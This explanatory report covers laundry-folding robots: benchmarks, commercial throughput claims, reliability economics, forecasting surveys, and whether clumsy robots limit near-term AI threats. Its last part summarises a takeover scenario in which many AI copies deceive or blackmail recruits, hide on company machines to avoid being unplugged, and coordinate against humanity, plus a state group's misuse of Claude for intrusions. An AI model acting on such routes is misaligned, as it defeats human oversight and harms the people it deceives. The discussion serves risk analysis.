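π0.5 never folded a towel on the humanoid, but it folded about one a minute in Xiaomi's tests, which used a stationary two-armed robot and 400 hours of towel demonstrations. The humanoid had to walk to the table first, and its 100 demonstrations, at up to 150 seconds each, would total about four hours at most. Its failure is evidence about one difficult robot with little training data, and doesn't show that current robots can't fold towels.

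The coding agents in RoboUniverse had no demonstrations and no chance to practise. A company that wanted a robot to fold towels would provide both. Liu and colleagues showed how much training can help when they trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 17,000 recorded attempts that GPT-6 Astra had made at other RoboUniverse tasks. Qwen's score on the 500 test tasks rose from 0.8 to 21.2 percent, and on one-armed picking and placing from 0 to 62.2 percent. The gain was much smaller on two-armed tasks with deformable objects, from 0 to 6.4 percent.

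The simulated cloth may also be at fault. RoboUniverse runs on Isaac Sim, which simulated a gripped T-shirt poorly in Hu and colleagues' tests. Each of Liu and colleagues' tasks comes with a program that completes it, so it must be possible to fold the simulated towel, but movements that would fold a real towel might still fail in the simulation. Repeating the agents' failed movements on a real robot with a similar towel would test this.

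Finally, a verifier may be stricter than the people who would use the robot. Many cooks would accept a lid that sits 6 millimetres off centre, and a household might accept a towel whose edges don't quite meet. A strict pass mark makes a benchmark more useful for comparing good models, but it can make a usable robot look incompetent. A verifier can also be too lenient. A test that checked only whether the button went down would pass a robot that pressed hard enough to break it.

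### What a benchmark of physical competence would have to report

A benchmark that aimed to measure how well a robot does a physical job would need to report more than a success rate. For towels, it would have to include:

- **The starting and finishing conditions.** A towel in a mixed heap is a different task from one lying flat on a table. The report should also state how neat the fold has to be and how much force the robot may use.
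- **Correct items per hour of real time.** The clock should keep running while the robot computes, waits for a server, retries or puts a failed towel back.
- **A person's rate with the same towels.** The person should fold by hand, not by teleoperation like the experts who serve as RoboDojo's reference.
- **All human help.** This includes remote control, untangling, restarting the robot and preparing the next towel, with the time each takes.
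- **The training data and practice.** The report should distinguish general training from data recorded with the same towels, on the same robot or in the same room.
- **Results after ordinary changes.** Researchers should move the camera, change the table and lighting, and introduce unfamiliar fabrics, then give a separate score for each change.
- **The number of trials and the range of times.** An average of 50 seconds could mean that every towel takes 50 seconds, or that most take 30 and a few take several minutes.

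RoboColosseum, the standard that Sunday Robotics has proposed, covers some of these points but not speed. It already has sites in many kinds of building, operators to run the trials, and recordings of the trials. Measuring speed would require little more than timing the robot and a person folding the same towels.

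## Robots folding in laundries, restaurants and homes

Two companies have compared their folding robots with people, and both robots were slower. Gobano says its towel folder reaches 68 percent of a worker's throughput, and Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, says its napkin folder reaches 60 percent. Both companies advertise these results because the robots kept working for most of a day and made very few mistakes.

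### Towels in a French laundry

Gobano's robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry in France. Its only job was to take white towels from a heap, fold them and stack them. The company told Popular Science that the robot succeeded with 99.5 percent of the towels.

The published account gives neither the number of towels nor the human rate. As an illustration, if a worker in that laundry folds a towel every 15 seconds, the robot takes about 22 seconds. Over the shift, it would handle about 2,900 towels and fail on about 15 of them.

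The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the robot puts a towel back on the heap and folds it properly an hour later, Gobano may well count one success and no failure. The 68 percent figure is more informative if the company measured it over all 18 hours, because every abandoned attempt would then lower it.

Gobano's robot also competes with other machines. *손으로 접던 수건, 로봇이 척척* (Money Today, 2026) describes a towel spreader that the operator of the Korean laundry service Laundrygo developed with an automation firm. A worker puts clean towels in a loading zone, and the machine spreads, aligns and stacks more than 800 an hour, about 2.5 times the laundry's previous rate. It doesn't fold yet, but the two firms plan to connect it to a folding machine. A large laundry that folds only towels would probably do better with this kind of equipment, while Gobano's robot makes more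 sense for a laundry that can't afford such a line or doesn't have room for it.

### Dyna's napkins

In spring 2025, Dyna announced that a pair of robot arms had folded napkins for 24 hours without human help. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes the task as taking a napkin from a stack, folding it four times and putting it in a bin. The success rate was 99.4 percent.

Accounts of the run give different numbers of napkins. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, and SiliconANGLE (2025) give more than 700. The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* gives over 800, Pierce more than 850, and the investment firm Salesforce Ventures more than 900, with a success rate of 99 percent. These numbers don't strictly contradict one another, since each is a minimum. They may also come from different runs.

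The comparison with a person is harder to explain. Dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by each napkin count gives the robot's average time per napkin. If the robot worked at 60 percent of human speed, a person would take 60 percent of that time.

| Napkins in 24 hours | Robot's time per napkin | Implied time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 123 s | 74 s |
| 800 | 108 s | 65 s |
| 850 | 102 s | 61 s |
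| 900 | 96 s | 58 s |

A minute is a long time for a person to spend on four folds, even to restaurant standards. Dyna may have measured the 60 percent during a quick stretch of the run, or timed a very careful person. Or it may have compared the robot's 850 napkins in 24 hours with one person's output in an eight-hour shift. In that case, the person would take about 20 seconds per napkin, and the robot's hourly rate would be only 20 percent of the person's. Neither Allinson nor SiliconANGLE gives the human rate, so the 60 percent is hard to interpret.

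The 24-hour run was also an internal test and did not take place in a restaurant. Dyna Robotics reported that its model, DYNA-1, could fold napkins at a customer's site without any training there, but the published success rate and speed are from the internal test. The company has since put robots to work for paying customers, which it says include hotels, restaurants and laundromats. *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself*, from heise online, reports that the robots run for up to 16 hours a day.

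The heise reporter watched one of these robots fold clothes at the CES trade show in January 2026. It often needed up to five tries to grab a corner of the fabric in the laundry basket, and the reporter was sure that human hands would be much faster. This is consistent with Dyna's claimed success rate of over 99 percent, because retries don't count as failures.

### What a long shift is worth

A robot that folds for 18 hours at 68 percent of human throughput does 18 × 0.68 = 12.2 hours of a person's work, or about one and a half eight-hour shifts. Dyna's 24 hours at 60 percent would replace 14.4 hours of a person's work, or only 4.8 hours if the true figure is 20 percent.

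These totals assume that nobody has to look after the robot. If people spend part of its running time supervising, untangling or repairing it, then

human hours saved = running hours × (relative throughput − attended share)

If an employee spends 10 minutes of every hour on Gobano's robot, the labor it saves over an 18-hour shift falls from 12.2 to 9.2 hours. If someone has to stand beside it all the time, the laundry loses 5.8 hours of labor per shift and would do better to have that person do the folding.

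The savings from using the robot also have to cover its price. If it costs $100,000 and works 300 days a year for four years, that is $83 per working day. If labour costs $20 an hour, an unattended 18-hour shift saves $245, which leaves $162 a day for repairs, electricity and profit. An eight-hour shift at the same speed saves $109 and leaves $26.

With these numbers, a robot that matched a person's speed but ran for only eight hours would save $160 a day, much less than the slower robot saves in 18 hours. Longer running hours are the main reason a company can sell a robot that folds more slowly than the people it replaces. But the laundry must have enough towels to keep the robot busy for 18 hours, and someone still has to bring the unfolded towels and take away the folded ones.

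### Why reliability comes before speed

A robot can only work a long shift alone if it doesn't get stuck. Allinson reports that Dyna's earlier models usually became unstable after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them.

Suppose that stops occur at random, m hours apart on average, and that nobody is there to restart the robot. In a shift of T hours, it will work for an average of

m × (1 − e^(−T/m)) hours

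| Average time between stops | Hours worked in an 18-hour shift | Human hours replaced at 68 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 18 hours | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 hours | 16.5 | 11.2 |

Doubling the speed of the robot in the first row would replace only one more human hour, while getting it to run for 18 hours between stops would replace nearly seven more. Once stops are rare, increasing the robot's speed replaces more human hours than making it even more reliable.

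Dyna's development followed this order. According to Allinson, its robot first needed frequent help, then ran alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours at limited throughput, and finally for 24 hours at a higher rate. Dyna trained it with a *reward model*, which scores progress much as RECAP's value function does. Gobano also chose reliability over speed from the start.

The usual success rate is a poor measure of a folding robot's reliability because it counts all failures equally. One failed towel in 200 may be a crooked fold that delays the work by a few seconds, or a tangle that stops the robot for the rest of the night. A laundry would want to know how many such stoppages to expect per week.

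Customers do care about speed. Dyna's co-founder York Yang said in an announcement carried by RoboticsTomorrow (2025) that hundreds of potential customers had put performance first, "measured by speed and quality". Companies also have a publicity reason to emphasise reliability, since a 99 percent success rate looks better in a headline than 60 percent of human speed.

### Sunday's folds in unfamiliar homes

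Homes are a harder test than a laundry full of white towels. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo, a wheeled robot controlled by the ACT-2 model, succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1 percent) to fold clothes in homes where it had not trained.

The robot took each garment from a pile or basket, folded it on a bed and added it to a stack. It folded nine types of garment, in sizes from XXS to 8XL. Sunday left out socks, bras and underwear because people usually pair or sort these instead of folding them. The company also shows a video of the robot folding a large towel, but towels were not among the nine types, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

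Sunday timed each fold from when the robot began to retrieve the garment until the garment was on the stack, including retries. Successful folds averaged 2 minutes 19 seconds, with a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds.

| Garment | Successful folds | Median time | One in ten took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts | 98 | 1 min 14 s | 1 min 47 s |
| Trousers | 84 | 2 min 4 s | 3 min 28 s |
| T-shirts | 309 | 2 min 15 s | 2 min 54 s |
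| Thin long-sleeved tops | 79 | 2 min 44 s | 4 min 0 s |
| All nine types | 778 | 2 min 13 s | 3 min 14 s |

ACT-2 averaged about 26 garments an hour. Even if each of its seven failed attempts had lasted ten minutes, they would have added only about five seconds per folded garment. A higher success rate would therefore raise throughput very little, and ACT-2 would have to fold faster to improve it substantially.

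Sunday shows a person folding matching garments beside the robot to compare neatness, but doesn't report the person's time. The robot's throughput would be about 22 percent of the person's if the person takes 30 seconds to fold a T-shirt, or 43 percent if the person takes a minute.

In 2022, SpeedFolding took 176 seconds per unfamiliar T-shirt and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Four years later, ACT-2 averaged 139 seconds per T-shirt and succeeded 99 percent of the time, while also fetching and stacking the shirts. The comparison is rough because the robots, shirts and standards differed, but the time per shirt fell by only about a fifth, while failures fell from one in five to one in a hundred.

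### The "Solve" standard

Sunday presents these results as the first example of a standard that it calls a *Solve*, defined as "reliable performance across a declared scope, at a stated adaptation cost". The three parts are:

- **Performance:** how well the robot does the task, including success, quality and speed. (An early news account of the proposal left out speed.)
- **Scope:** the objects, places and starting conditions for which the company claims this performance.
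- **Adaptation cost:** the extra data, demonstrations, training, human intervention or changes to the system that each new site requires.

ACT-2 covers unfamiliar rooms, different beds and lighting, and crumpled clothes in baskets, in piles or on the floor. The company reports no adaptation to individual homes, because it used the same model in all of them and recorded no demonstrations there.

To explain why it considers scope important, Sunday also reports an experiment in which it trained versions of the model on different amounts of general data, then gave them all the same final training in its own rooms. The version without general data succeeded in 96 percent of trials under familiar conditions but only 14 percent under unfamiliar ones. The version with all the data succeeded in every trial under both. A company that tested the first version only in its own rooms could have advertised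 a 96 percent success rate for a robot that would fail in most homes.

The standard is clearly better than a success rate alone, but it sets no minimum score, so each company decides what "reliable" means. It also doesn't require companies to report how long a human takes to do the same task. A company can make the task easier by declaring a narrow scope, though buyers would be able to see that scope.

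Success rates also depend on how a test defines success. In Sunday's test, a fold succeeded if the robot folded and stacked the garment without help. Graders scored neatness separately, starting from five stars and removing one for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The success rate would be 97.5 percent if only folds with at least four stars counted, and 73 percent if only perfect folds did.

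The company also trained four copies of the model, each on a single demonstration of a different new folding technique. All four then successfully used their technique on a garment that was not in this training. If this holds up in larger tests, people could show the robot once how they like their shirts folded.

Sunday's robot can also vacuum, tidy toys and make coffee, but the company hasn't tested these skills against its standard. Benjie Holson, who set the 15 household challenges, warns in IEEE Spectrum that basic laundry folding is in a "sweet spot" for current techniques, so a robot that folds well may still be poor at other chores.

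### Robots for sale to households

Two early rival folding machines, Laundroid and FoldiMate, never reached ordinary households. *Laundroid the laundry-folding robot will take your (least-favourite) job* (Siegel, 2015) describes a large cabinet that three Japanese companies had been developing since 2008 to wash, dry, sort and fold clothes. At CES in 2018, a reporter put her own T-shirt into a $16,000 Laundroid prototype instead of one of the prepared demonstration shirts. When the machine opened about 15 minutes later, the drawer was empty, according to The Verge's *This $16,000 robot uses artificial intelligence to sort and fold laundry*.

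Weave began delivering its laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2026, for $7,999 or $450 a month. KTVU's *San Francisco tech company debuts laundry-folding robot* reports that it pairs socks and folds towels, pillowcases and most clothing, but not bedsheets or large blankets. It takes up about 6 by 5 feet and needs a stable internet connection. Popular Science says it takes two minutes or more per item.

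Weave Robotics' home laundry robot, Isaac 0, folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but relies on remote corrections by Weave's employees for items such as trousers and pillowcases, according to Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* (2026). Each correction takes 5 to 10 seconds, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, and the employee sees the clothes through the robot's cameras.

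The corrections take little time. If 10 items in a load each need a 10-second correction, the employee spends less than two minutes on a load that would take a person about 20 minutes to fold. But someone has to be available whenever a robot gets stuck, and many customers may do their laundry on the same evening. *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics*, by the investment research firm Sacra, warns that companies that rely too often on remote help end up needing one operator for every robot shift.

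Isaac 0 is expensive for the amount of work it saves. A household that folds four loads a week and keeps the robot for the two years of its warranty would pay about $19 a load. If folding a load by hand takes 20 minutes, that is $58 per hour of folding avoided, not counting the time spent bringing the clothes to the robot and putting them away. The price may be easier to justify for a family with more laundry, which would pay less per load, or for people who can't fold clothes themselves.

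Its successor, Isaac 1, moves around the home and costs about the same. Weave says it can also make beds and pick up clutter, but TechRadar reports that it will still need remote operators for some tasks. The Gadgeteer notes that buyers won't know how well it works until the first deliveries in California.

LG's CLOiD robot took 30 seconds to fold a towel laid out in front of it, which a person could do in a few seconds. BGR's *Goodbye Folding Laundry* reports that LG trained it on tens of thousands of hours of household tasks. Visitors to CES also saw it slowly fold a basket of white towels, according to Hunker's *Laundry-Folding Robot Steals The Spotlight With Groundbreaking CES Debut*. Someone may have handed it each towel, since it reportedly couldn't take one from a hamper. LG has announced neither a price nor a release date.

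1X's humanoid robot Neo depends on people even more. Popular Science describes it attempting laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. Sacra's *Commercial Laundry as Training Ground* says 1X uses remote experts for harder tasks.

Remote control can take more human time than the chore itself, as it did in iFlyBot-VLA's slow demonstrations. A remotely controlled robot may spare its owner some work and provide recordings that help train a policy, but it doesn't reduce total human labour. A video of Neo folding a shirt is therefore evidence of what its arms and its operator can do, unless 1X states that the robot was working alone.

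### Who measured these results

| Robot | Task and setting | Length of test | Success | Speed | Human help | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gobano | Towels from a heap, French laundry | 18 hours | 99.5 percent | 68 percent of a worker's throughput | Designed to recover alone | Gobano |
| Dyna | Napkins from a stack, company test | 24 hours | 99.4 percent | 96–123 s per napkin; 60 percent of human speed | None | Dyna |
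| Sunday's Memo | Nine types of garment, unfamiliar homes | 785 attempts, about 30 hours of folding | 99.1 percent | 139 s per garment | None during successful folds | Sunday |
| Isaac 0 | Mixed loads, customers' homes | Not stated | Not stated | 30–90 minutes per load | Remote corrections of 5–10 s | Weave |
| CLOiD | One towel, trade show | One towel | Not stated | 30 s | A person laid out the towel | CNET |
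| Neo | Household chores | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Remote control | Not stated |

All three success rates above 99 percent come from the companies that make the robots. Humanoid.guide, a website that follows the industry, praises Sunday for disclosing more than almost anyone else but calls the results "self-graded homework", because the company also chose the homes and the task. Sunday fixed the scoring rules beforehand, had a second person review every grade and published the videos, so outsiders can check the folds but not how the company chose the homes. Its report also doesn't give the number of homes. If most of the 785 attempts took place in a few of them, the result for a new home is less certain than the stated margin of 0.3 points suggests.

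A single long run can also succeed by luck. A robot that stops once every eight hours on average has about a 5 percent chance of running for 24 hours without a stop. A company that tried ten such runs would have a 40 percent chance of at least one success to announce. Nothing suggests that Dyna or Gobano did this, but neither has published all its runs.

People can easily leave out human help without meaning to mislead. "No intervention" usually means that nobody touched or controlled the robot while it worked, but someone may still have delivered the towels, removed unsuitable items, cleaned the cameras or restarted the software between runs. This work belongs in the attended share, and a laundry needs to know about it to work out how much labour the robot will save.

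The outside evidence doesn't amount to a proper measurement. CNET's 30 seconds for CLOiD and heise's account of Dyna's missed grips are observations at a trade show. New Atlas examined Weave's claim that Isaac 0 had folded for over 2,000 hours and was handling more than 1,000 pounds of laundry a week, and found that this wasn't much. If a load weighs 10 pounds, 1,000 pounds is about 100 loads, or 50 to 150 hours of folding, which one robot could do in a week by working day and night.

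Customers' accounts are more useful, because customers see the robot when it works badly. Craig and Michelle Taylor, who own a laundromat in Sacramento, were among the first in their business to use a folding robot. They say in Laundromat Resource's *The Robots are HERE! with Craig and Michelle Taylor* that it started slowly and was still learning, and that it has not replaced any employees but already frees them for other work. The Taylors also use it to attract customers through live streams and press coverage, so a robot could be worth having in their shop even if it saved little labour.

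The large comparison at 124 sites, *RoboColosseum*, used outside operators but tested none of the robots in the table. A laundry could fill the gap fairly cheaply by counting the acceptable towels its robot and its staff each produce over a month, and recording every minute anyone spends on the robot.

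## What slow manipulation implies about near-term threats from robots

A robot that needs more than two minutes to fold a T-shirt does not look very dangerous. It is tempting to conclude that AI in general can't be very dangerous yet either. Written out, the argument is:

1. Serious threats from AI require robots that can do the manual work people do.
2. Robots do this work slowly, and only in a few kinds of places.
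3. That will stay true for many years.
4. Serious threats from AI are therefore not near.

The benchmarks and the trials in laundries and homes support the second statement. The conclusion also depends on whether serious threats need such robots and how long robots will stay slow and narrow.

### Roboticists who find the limits reassuring

A group of robotics experts wrote in *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world* (World Economic Forum, 2018) that pessimists "can relax". They expected robots to remain clearly recognisable as machines for at least two decades, and their list of reasons began with hands and touch. Ken Goldberg, who later calculated the 100,000-year data gap, told the Rotman School of Management (2020) that the idea of superintelligence dominating humans was "science fiction" and that people were far superior to machines in general intelligence and dexterity.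 AI models have since learned to solve research-level mathematics problems, so the argument now depends more on dexterity.

Recent statements tend to be narrower. Supercar Blondie's *Optimus might not be prime* paraphrases Goldberg as seeing no reason to fear a takeover by humanoid robots for now. An interview in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* mentions a debate at which 80 percent of 3,000 people who work in robotics said robots would not replace human workers soon. Both statements could be right and AI could still be dangerous, because a machine can do harm without being humanoid or good enough to hold down a job.

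Experts on AI risk mostly worry about things other than robots. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, MIT researchers asked a panel of 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk. When the experts named their top three concerns, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent the centralisation of power, and 22.1 percent disinformation. They thought the information sector and national security were the most exposed, followed by finance and insurance. Little of this requires physical dexterity, apart from the manufacture of some weapons.

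The panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But its definition of a catastrophe included either a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion, and the second is a much lower bar. The study is therefore better evidence of which risks these experts expect to cause harm than of how severe they expect the harm to be.

### Threats that need no hands

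The table sorts some threats by the manual skill a machine would need.

| Threat | Manual skill the machine needs | Who does the remaining manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | People who maintain the computers |
| Fraud, blackmail or persuasion | None | Victims and paid helpers |
| Armed drone or hijacked vehicle | Almost none, since it only has to steer | People who build, charge and arm it |
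| Hacked or faulty home robot | None beyond moving | Its owner |
| Biological or chemical weapon | None if people do the laboratory work, a good deal if they don't | People or automated equipment |
| AI that keeps factories and power stations running without people | A very wide range | Nobody |

An example from the first row is a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, while the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The break-ins were not a catastrophe, but they required no robot.

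Armed drones need a body but not hands. A drone has to fly to its target and explode or drop something, and steering is a form of locomotion, which engineers can simulate much better than cloth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16 million drones and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most of those drones were presumably unarmed, but the war in Ukraine raised production of the small drones that pilots steer through an on-board camera to over 2 million a year, and that production started in workshops rather than conventional factories.

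People still build these drones, charge them, attach the explosives and steer many of them. An AI system that lost all human help would soon run out of drones. This dependence does little to reduce the threat from a government or an armed group, which already has plenty of people to do the work.

A home robot can do harm through its weight, speed or cameras. Security researchers have found flaws in commercial robots, including vacuum cleaners and walking robots, that would let an outsider take control of them or watch through their cameras. Some folding robots also have a remote connection so that the maker's employees can help with difficult garments. An intruder who got into that connection could see inside the home and control the robot's arms, and could do damage without the dexterity that folding requires.

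Accidents don't require dexterity either. Industrial robots have killed and injured workers within their reach, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits have accused robot makers of neglecting safety. The accusations are unproven, but their merit doesn't depend on how well the robots handle objects. In his essay on dexterity, Brooks separately discusses the unsolved problem of making two-legged robots safe to stand near while they walk. If a 60-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 5 metres.

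Slowness offers some protection from a robot's arms. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so an arm at 0.2 metres per second carries one twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at 1 metre per second. Engineers who double the speed of a folding robot will quadruple the energy of an accidental blow, unless they also make the arm lighter. Slow movement is therefore a good reason to worry less about being hit by a nearby robot, but not a reason to worry less about AI in general.

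### People as hands

AI could also get people to do the manual work, as Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes). He assumes AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and asks what would happen if they coordinated against humanity. He leaves aside why they might.

His first step is to estimate how many there would be. Suppose that training such a system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could then provide

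10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough guesses, but even a hundredth as many copies would make a very large organisation.

The copies could then earn money by trading or doing research, and use it to rent servers and recruit people. They might pay some recruits and deceive or blackmail others. The recruits could buy property in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to tell what it was for. The AI systems could also operate robots or military equipment remotely. Karnofsky says we should worry about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down civilisation "just by using the Internet".

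He considers several objections. People could unplug the servers, but he thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find some computers that nobody could easily shut down, for example by hiding what they were doing on a company's own machines. AI systems belonging to different companies and governments might keep one another in check, but not if they cooperated. There would probably be warning signs, but people often fail to prevent civil wars despite warning signs.

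A further objection is that human helpers are unreliable. Any of them might talk to the police, do the work badly or stop, and the risk of exposure grows with their number. If each helper has a 1 percent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that it stays secret is about 90 percent with ten helpers and less than 1 percent with 500. Karnofsky could reply that most helpers needn't know there is a plan. People already take jobs over the internet from employers they never meet, and a worker who installs servers in a rented building has no particular reason to be suspicious.

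The scale of the manual work therefore matters a lot. A few paid or deceived people might be able to do something terrible in a laboratory, but they could not replace the people who run mines, power stations and chip factories. Karnofsky's scenario eventually includes factories that build robots and military equipment, and at that point the quality of robot hands starts to matter.

### Where AI still needs human hands

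A data centre needs people to replace failed parts, and the power station that supplies it needs people to maintain pumps, valves and cables. Much of this work takes place in unstructured settings, where a technician may have to reach behind a pipe, loosen a rusted bolt and notice that a seal is worn. No two repairs are quite alike, and the same kind of variety makes a heap of laundry difficult for robots.

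As long as robots can't do this work, an AI system that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. This is a good reason to think that AI could not replace humanity in the next few years, whatever its goals. But it wouldn't deter an attacker who only wants to cause damage and doesn't need to keep the power stations running afterwards. An AI system could also misjudge how much it depends on people, or leave people alive and at work while taking most decisions away from them.

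Laboratory work is an intermediate case, because machines can do much of it. Automated laboratories use plates with rows of small wells in standard positions, and a machine moves measured drops of liquid between them. Like a towel-folding machine, it is fast and precise because the objects it handles are in known positions. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which the AI model GPT-5 designed successive rounds of protein-making reactions. Ginkgo's equipment ran the reactions and returned the results, while people prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines.

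The experiment suggests that AI can do a useful amount of laboratory work without a dexterous robot if someone has built the equipment and keeps it supplied. Robots' clumsiness is therefore a weaker safeguard in an automated laboratory than in a power station. Such laboratories are expensive, though, and their owners can check what a customer or an AI model has ordered. A person still has to clear a jammed plate or carry out a procedure that the machines weren't designed for.

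### Laundry in the expert surveys

How long AI will need human hands is partly a forecasting question, and AI researchers have been forecasting laundry folding since 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences when various milestones would become feasible, including the ability to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The organisation AI Impacts has repeated the survey several times, and a separate group asked a similar question in 2019.

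| Survey | Forecast for folding laundry |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 percent chance within 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022 |
| 2019 (separate survey) | 55 percent chance by 2029 (median answer) |
| 2022 | 50 percent date later than the survey itself, in the summer of 2022 |
| 2023 | Better than even chance by 2033 |

The 2022 entry had to be later than the 2016 forecast, because the date forecast in 2016 had already passed and the survey's method can't produce a date in the past. The researchers fit each person's answers to a curve that starts at the date of the survey. In the journal version of the later surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and find that 15 had moved later.

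The 2016 forecast was clearly too early. In 2026, Sunday's robot still needed 139 seconds per T-shirt, five to seven times as long as a shop assistant who takes 20 to 30 seconds. The forecast is easier to defend as a claim about feasibility, which is what the survey asked about. The 2023 edition defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". But several well-funded companies have chosen to build laundry-folding robots, and none has shown one that matches a shop assistant's speed.

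The 2023 forecast runs to 2033. If the time per T-shirt kept falling as slowly as it did between SpeedFolding in 2022 and Sunday's robot, it would still be about 90 seconds by then. However, two robots are too few to establish a trend, and a couple of rounds of one form of practice raised a folding robot's throughput by half. It seems possible that a robot will fold as fast as a shop assistant by 2033, although the published times don't yet suggest it.

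The survey forecasts were less accurate about the order of events than about the dates. In 2016, the researchers expected robots to fold laundry about six years before a two-legged robot could beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, which they expected in 11.8 years, or early 2028. Robots have since beaten Bolt's time over 100 metres, and Nautilus reports that they can run a half marathon faster than a human. Robots may well meet the 5-kilometre forecast on time or early, but laundry folding is already years behind its forecast. Machine-learning researchers apparently underestimated the difficulty of manipulation much more than that of running.

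These numbers come from small groups. Thirty people answered the laundry question in 2016. In the 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 16 people gave a probability for the first ten years, and their answers ranged from 10 to 100 percent. Around 250 people answered the 2023 question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each answer and how they combine the curves.

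Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half of their respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers gave an even chance within 17 years that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, while the second group's gave an even chance within 34 years.

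### All tasks, all jobs and a house to wire

Respondents to the same survey gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ by 69 years, but they suggest that people may think of manual work when they hear "occupation" and not when they hear "task". If so, the gap partly reflects how much longer researchers expect it to take to automate manual work.

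The gap persisted in the edition that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, where the dates had moved to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents also gave a median probability of 10 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Evidently many of them don't think the late automation of jobs guarantees safety. But the extinction question set no deadline, so their answers don't show whether they expect the danger before or after capable robots.

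One milestone from 2023, installing the electrical wiring in a new home, is a better guide to repair work than laundry is. The AI would get a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would get, with no further help. The respondents expected this in 17 years, in about 2040, before AI could routinely prove publishable theorems (22 years) or solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem (27 years). AI has since advanced at mathematics much faster than they expected, so the order may be wrong again, in the same direction as it was for running and laundry.

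Brooks's dates are similar. He doesn't expect a profitable humanoid with some dexterity before 2035. He expects plenty of humanoid robots by about 2040, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that he calls hopes of matching human hands soon "pure fantasy thinking" and considers industrial grippers and suction cups the only robust options at scale. A roboticist quoted in *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs* likewise rules out capable humanoids within ten years, and says he wants to prevent a bubble that would damage the field when it burst.

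It is too early to score these predictions, and they could come true without settling much about threats, because they concern humanoids and human-like hands. Brooks could be right even if stationary robots with two pincers did profitable work in thousands of laundries, kitchens and warehouses. Physical Intelligence's success with Holson's household tasks also shows that simple grippers can do more than even a well-informed sceptic expected.

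### How quickly a skill could spread

Once one robot has learned a skill, its maker can copy the policy to every robot of the same design within hours, whereas each human worker has to learn the job separately. A single breakthrough could therefore change what thousands of robots do almost at once, and gradual progress in the past would give little warning. If π0.7's reported success with a new robot holds up, companies may even be able to copy some skills between designs, though they would copy the mistakes and security flaws as well.

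A company can copy a policy to many robots, but copying doesn't widen the range of conditions the policy can handle. Even good policies did much worse in the benchmarks when conditions changed. More training data should help, but someone has to collect it in many kinds of places.

Building more robots takes time. Denain and Rivière consider how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although Western companies could convert car factories in six to ten months. Most components are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one important type a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current output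 could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of these reducers went to humanoids.

If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly increase production to 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly to 5 to 10 million. Ten million a year would be one new robot for every 500 people of working age, using Karnofsky's estimate of 5 billion. The change would be noticeable, but people would still do most of the world's manual work in the early 2030s.

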